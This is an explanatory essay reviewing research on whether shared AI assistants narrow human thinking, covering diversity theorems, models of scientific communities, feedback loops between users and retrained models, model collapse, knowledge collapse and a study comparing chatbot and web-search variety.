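Some assistants now choose on the user's behalf. The first experiment in *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) used old data from 1,000 Facebook users. GPT-4o repeatedly chose between two pages that a user followed, but was not told that the user followed both. In one version it had no information about the user, and in another it had a description of the user and ten other pages they liked. The researchers compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. The pages varied widely in popularity, with 12,353 followers in the data for Eminem and 69 for Edith Piaf.

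Both versions slightly favoured popular pages, by 0.21 standard deviations without personal information and 0.08 with it. The personalised version narrowed the range of topics in each user's selection more than the other did. It kept selecting what was most typical of each user, so users would have stayed distinct from one another but seen less that was new.

In the second experiment, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and agents chose for them from the same lists. An agent that knew nothing about the person picked items that were far more popular than people's own choices, by 2.2 standard deviations, though its selections were more varied. A personalised agent picked items that were less popular than people's own choices, and its selections were narrower by one of two measures of variety. Matz told CBS News that language models predict what is most likely and "by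 definition, that's average" (*AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*). Her results are more complicated, since an agent with enough information about a person can make less conventional choices than that person does.

These comparisons isolate the agents' effect on what gets chosen, but nobody experienced the results of the choices. A user who is bored by a popular film that an agent booked has not adopted the agent's preferences. In the same experiment, some participants saw lists that ChatGPT had sorted, with or without personal information, while others saw them in random order. The sorting made almost no difference to what people chose, which is some evidence against conformity. People who make their own choices may be harder to influence than those who let an agent choose or finish their sentences.

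### Why a group needs different views

Agreement is good evidence only if people reached it separately. Suppose 1,000 managers each estimate how much a new policy will help, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If n people are equally accurate, averaging their estimates is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If consulting the same assistant gives their errors a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,000 managers are worth about ten. Adding a million more would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

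Variety can also help a group that is searching for a solution. Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known argument for this in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their simulation, 2,000 solutions lie around a circle, each with a random value from 0 to 100. Each solver checks the solutions a few fixed distances ahead, moves whenever it finds a better one, and stops when it finds none. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped. Groups of ten solvers chosen at random reached an average of about 94.5, while groups of the ten best individual solvers reached about 92.6. The best solvers searched in similar ways, so they got stuck in the same places.

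Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which a small example illustrates. There are four possible explanations for why an employee's work has slipped, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Manager A can move from the first or second explanation to the fourth, but if she starts with the third she stays there. Manager B can move from the third to the fourth, but cannot move from the first or second. Across the four starting points, A alone averages 3.75 and B alone averages 2.75. Two managers who both think like A still average 3.75, while A and B together always reach 4.

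The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes gets stuck, and that every solution short of the best can be improved by somebody in the pool. A large enough random group will then almost certainly include everyone it needs to reach the best solution. But if the pool is big enough, the top performers will all be copies of the best solver, so they will all get stuck in the same places.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem needed an extra condition to be true. She argued that even then it had little content, because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. A and B do well together only because B has exactly the skill that A lacks. Thompson attributed the simulation's result to randomness, which computer scientists already knew could improve a search, and objected to drawing lessons about human diversity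 from that result.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that the differences between solvers, rather than the random way of choosing them, explain the simulation's result. But Patrick Grim and colleagues found that year that the result depends on the problem. When good solutions lie close together, so that skill at one part of the problem carries over to another, the best individuals can outperform a diverse group. Thompson is right that the theorem can't show that diverse groups are generally better than expert ones. But the argument about shared assistants depends only on the weaker claim that a second copy of the same thinker can't help when the first is stuck.

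In Kevin Zollman's models of scientific communities, published in 2007 and 2010, each scientist chooses between an old treatment and a new one that is in fact slightly better. She uses whichever she thinks is better, then adjusts her beliefs based on her own results and those of her contacts. If the first trials of the new treatment go badly by chance and everyone hears about them, everyone may return to the old one. Nobody then tests the new treatment, so nobody discovers the mistake. In the simulations, scientists with fewer contacts took longer to agree but were more often right.

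A rough calculation shows why. Say unlucky results give each of ten scientists a one-in-five chance of wrongly giving up on the new treatment. The chance that all ten give up is about one in ten million if each sees only her own results, but one in five if they all rely on the same results. Zollman's real-world example is stomach ulcers. Most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers after a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach. The idea revived only in the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that bacteria do cause ulcers.

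Variety also has a drawback in these models, because scientists who never agree keep giving some patients the worse treatment. Zollman therefore argues that variety should last only long enough for people to test the alternatives. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that limiting contact helps only when the problem is hard, for example when the treatments differ little and each scientist has few results.

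An assistant that gives every scientist the same summary of the early trials could have the same effect as putting them all in touch with one another. Reducing contact between them wouldn't help if they still relied on the same source. Hao and colleagues found that papers building on the same AI paper cited one another 22 per cent less than papers building on the same non-AI paper. Across their sample, pairs of papers that shared a source but didn't cite each other were usually further apart in topic than pairs that did, but they also included the most similar pairs, apparently because some scientists were doing nearly the same work without knowing it.

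Kaggle contests hint at the harm shared mistakes can do. During a contest, entrants see how their programs score on one part of the hidden data, but their scores on a second part decide the winners. Burtch found that scores fell further from the first part to the second in contests where the programs were more alike, as they would if entrants had all fitted their programs to the same quirks in the first part. This is only a correlation, and having too little data in the first part could both mislead entrants and push them towards the same solution.

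## Whether narrowing feeds on itself

An assistant that gives many people the same answer could make their thinking more alike just once, or it could start a loop. In a loop, people would adopt the assistant's common answers, publish work based on them and rate similar answers highly. Developers would then train the next model on that text and those ratings, and it would give the common answers even more often.

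Researchers have observed several links in this loop, but they have mostly only modelled the loop as a whole.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People adopt a model's common answers | Observed in randomised experiments, usually as a small effect |
| They publish the results and rate answers accordingly | Publishing observed, for example in peer reviews; little direct evidence on ratings |
| Developers train later models on text from earlier ones | Observed, sometimes as a deliberate choice |
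| Later models become narrower as a result | Observed in small models trained largely on model output |
| The whole loop repeats | Modelled, with one suggestive study of real users |

The loop can happen without new training, because many assistants search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated models that retrieved documents based on their own earlier answers, and found that their responses collapsed. It warns that human writers could cause the same problem. If someone asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made, then writes an article about them in her own words, she puts the model's list back on the web, and a program that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag her article.

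### Three ideas, round by round

Suppose 60 per cent of people hold one idea about money and happiness, 30 per cent hold a second and 10 per cent a third. A model learns these shares and sharpens them with a power of 2, as in the earlier example of three arguments, so it gives the three ideas 78, 20 and 2 per cent of the time. In each round, half the people keep their idea and half take the model's answer. Developers then train a new model on the resulting shares, and it sharpens them again.

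| Round | First idea | Second idea | Third idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 79% | 18% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 96% | 4% | under 1% | 1.1 |

If the rounds continue, sharpening makes the first idea replace the others completely. Without sharpening, the model would give each idea exactly as often as people held it, and the shares would stay at about 60, 30 and 10 however many people consulted it.

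Suppose a fifth of people always think unaided, so their ideas stay at 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Everyone else follows the same rule as before, and each model learns from both groups. Overall, the shares settle at about 92, 6 and 2 per cent. If half the people think unaided, the shares settle at about 77, 17 and 5. The unaided fifth keep the third idea from falling below 2 per cent, which is a fifth of their 10 per cent. But they have little effect on the ideas of people who use the model, more than 99 per cent of whom end up with the first idea.

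The example also assumes that people who take the model's answer forget what they thought before. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, assume instead that each writer has a lasting preference for a certain style. In their model, a writer's style settles at

(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × model's style

where λ is the pressure to conform, from 0 to 1. If λ is ½ for everyone, any two writers end up half as far apart as their preferences. Retraining the model on their writing changes the style they share, but it doesn't bring them any closer together. A loop can therefore run indefinitely while the narrowing stops early. Thejaswi and colleagues' model covers style, and people may hold on to a favourite way of writing more firmly than to an idea they came up with that morning.

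### Model collapse

*Model collapse* is the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models. It could happen even if nobody read what the models wrote, so it differs from the loop above, though people often confuse the two.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, shows how narrowing feeds on itself in a simple case. Le trained a model that predicts each word from the two before it on 30,000 tokens of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then had each model write the training text for the next. A word that appears once in the 30,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being missing from the next text, and a model of this kind can't bring it back. After 12 generations, the training text had only 20 per cent of its original coverage of rare words. Adding fresh human text in each generation limited the loss. With 10 per cent fresh text, 49 per cent of the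 coverage remained, and with 50 per cent fresh text, 86 per cent did. Keeping all the earlier text as well as adding new text prevented the loss altogether.

Selecting typical text made the narrowing much worse. In a test with OPT-125m, a small language model, Le kept only half of each generation's output. When Le kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability, coverage of rare words fell to 5 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when the half was chosen at random. Keeping the most likely text is close to what sharpening does in the example of the three ideas.

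Large commercial models may never collapse in this way. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research and concluded that several of the best-known scenarios are easy to avoid. Some depend on conditions unlike those in real training. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) proves that, in its mathematical model, even a small amount of clean data reduces the damage. But avoiding model collapse wouldn't stop people's thinking from converging, since a model that hasn't collapsed can still give a million students the same argument.

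### When cheap answers replace learning

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) looks at narrowing in people, and defines *knowledge collapse* as the progressive narrowing of the information available to them. In its simulation, people can learn by traditional methods, which can turn up anything in the full range of knowledge, or use a cheaper AI that mostly returns knowledge near the centre of that range. Public knowledge is estimated from the 100 most recent things people learned. When AI made learning 20 per cent cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than without the discount.

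The "truth" here is the whole range of knowledge, so losing rare knowledge counts as an error. The figure of 2.3 comes from the model's default settings and isn't a real-world estimate. Peterson also points out that people, unlike AI models, can choose what they learn from, and can prevent the collapse if they value rare knowledge enough to spend more to get it.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses the same term for a different process, in which people stop learning and so stop adding to shared knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor who studies a patient's illness learns about the patient, which helps her, and about the disease, which mostly helps other doctors. If AI tells her how to treat the patient, she has less reason to study, and other doctors lose what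 she would have discovered.

General knowledge also goes out of date. If X is its current precision (the reciprocal of its variance), its precision in the next period is

1 / (1/(X + E) + D)

where E is what people's effort adds and D is the uncertainty that a changing world adds. Suppose D is 0.05. If E is 1, X can stay at 4 indefinitely. If AI leads people to halve their effort, so that E is 0.5, X falls to about 2.9. In the full model it falls further, because studying a case is less useful to someone who knows less about the disease, so people reduce their effort again.

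Whether this ends in collapse depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. If people respond less than this, better AI advice lowers general knowledge, but it still recovers to a stable level from any positive starting amount. If they respond more, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and once AI advice is accurate enough, every society loses all of it. Under a further assumption, making AI advice more accurate raises long-run welfare up to a point and then lowers it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators could deliberately make the advice less precise.

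*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that this collapse occurs only if people cut their effort that sharply. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is identical, including in their preferences, and that generations don't overlap. That rules out a steady group who would go on learning anyway. The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, some general knowledge survives even in the worst case.

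There are signs of the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But if programmers had already answered most of the common questions, Stack Overflow could lose many visitors without losing much knowledge. Their model also concerns the accuracy of shared knowledge rather than its variety, so it only indirectly supports the claim that thinking grows more alike.

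### Mistaking an echo for a second opinion

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that people and AI will become confident in the same false beliefs, which will then be hard to correct. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant that remote workers are less committed, and developers train the next version on conversations like hers. When that version agrees with her, she takes its answer as independent support, although it partly reflects what people like her told the earlier version. She then states her view more confidently, and those statements help train the version after that.

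In the mathematical model, people keep gathering evidence of their own and also consult one AI. The group settles on a false answer if

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI > 1

where a trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. With 100 people, trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly at the threshold. At or below it, everyone reaches the truth in the end. Popular assistants have so many users that the condition looks easy to meet, but Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each person tends to shrink as a group grows. Their key assumption is that nobody corrects for the double counting.

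They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised their own opinions, and on all four topics they converged near an extreme. A language model played both the people and the authority, so the result may reflect how readily models agree more than how readily people do.

Qiu and colleagues then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, which holds about a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in the users' own messages, especially about morality, politics and religion. On those subjects, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of the three version changes they could study. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to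 a loss of variety after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

This is the only direct evidence here for the whole loop, and Qiu and colleagues call it preliminary. New versions differ in many ways besides having more recent human data. People might, for example, start using a more capable model for a narrower range of tasks. The researchers suggest that AI companies are best placed to run a proper test because they can randomly vary what their chatbots do.

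### Chatbots compared with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, found that newer generations of models offered a wider range of knowledge than older ones. If the loop were already strong, the range should have narrowed. The researchers tested 27 models, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War. Each model responded to 200 differently worded prompts per topic, some with help from web pages and some from memory alone. The researchers then split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing.

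They measured variety by an effective number of claims, the exponential of

−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the claims' shares. For comparison, they applied the same measure to the top 40 Google results for each topic.

The most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 2,621, which was 15.7 per cent below web search's 3,110. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), which announced the findings in September, wrongly described GPT-5 as at least 18.7 per cent less varied than search. That figure is how much more varied search was than GPT-5. Most models trailed search by much more. The average score was about 940 when models answered from memory and 1,600 when they could draw on web pages. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, and in five of eight countries, claims about local topics matched English Wikipedia significantly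 more than Wikipedia in the local language.

But variety rose from one generation to the next in every family of models except Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. A feedback loop may still have slowed the rise, but any narrowing it caused in these models was weaker than whatever was increasing variety. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, however, found that each model's answers had become more similar to one another since 2024. Both findings can be true if newer models include more detail in answers that otherwise resemble one another.

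The comparison with Google measures what is available, not what people take in. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways. Someone who reads one long answer from GPT-5 may come across more claims than someone who reads only the first search result, which may be the same page for everyone who searches for that topic. The study also counts false claims towards variety, so a higher score isn't always better.

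### What could stop the loop

**Rewards for being distinctive** could lead people to reject common answers. The best evidence from practice is Burtch's finding that Kaggle competitors' code became more similar, but their methods did not clearly do so. The other support is theoretical, including Raghavan's model of competition. Thejaswi and colleagues are less hopeful. In their model, people can conform more than is good for the group because much of the benefit of one writer's distinctive style goes to others.

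People may also **avoid prose that sounds like AI**. Some words that spread through scientific papers after 2022 became rarer once readers associated them with chatbots. This evidence covers only vocabulary. A student who deletes "delve" from her essay may still keep the chatbot's argument, and a teacher would then find it harder to tell where the argument came from.

**Varied models** help in laboratory tests. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, repeatedly retrained them on their combined output, and measured how well they predicted human text. A single model did best at first but deteriorated quickly. Four models did best on average over ten rounds, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues,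 2026) shows theoretically that replacing several specialised AI systems with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

Hodel and West's models differed because each started with separate text. Large companies train their models on much of the same web, and the models often give similar answers, so having five popular assistants may protect less against narrowing than having five different models did in the experiment. Letting assistants consult varied web pages also helps, as the Copenhagen results show, but *DIVERGE* (2026) finds that assistants make too little use of the variety in the pages they retrieve.

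**Fresh data** has the strongest experimental support, at least against model collapse, but people have to keep producing it. In Le's model, a correct answer is worth 1, minus 0.3 if people find it out for themselves and minus nothing if they ask an AI. If the AI is right more than 70 per cent of the time, people switch to asking it, so they write down fewer new facts and its accuracy falls. Below 70 per cent, they go back to finding things out. The AI therefore settles at 70 per cent accuracy, and people are no better off than without it. If 5 per cent of facts change in each round and the AI copies the rest perfectly, about 12 per cent of the text it trains on has to be fresh to keep it at that accuracy.

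In this model the loop limits itself well before knowledge disappears. People also do much better if they can check answers with little effort. When that effort is set at 0.05, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93, because people who find a mistake correct it and record the right answer. Le hasn't tested this part of the model with real users, and it depends on people being able to tell that an answer is wrong. A traveller who misses a train will stop trusting an assistant's timetable, but a student who receives the most common argument about money and happiness may have no reason to look for another.
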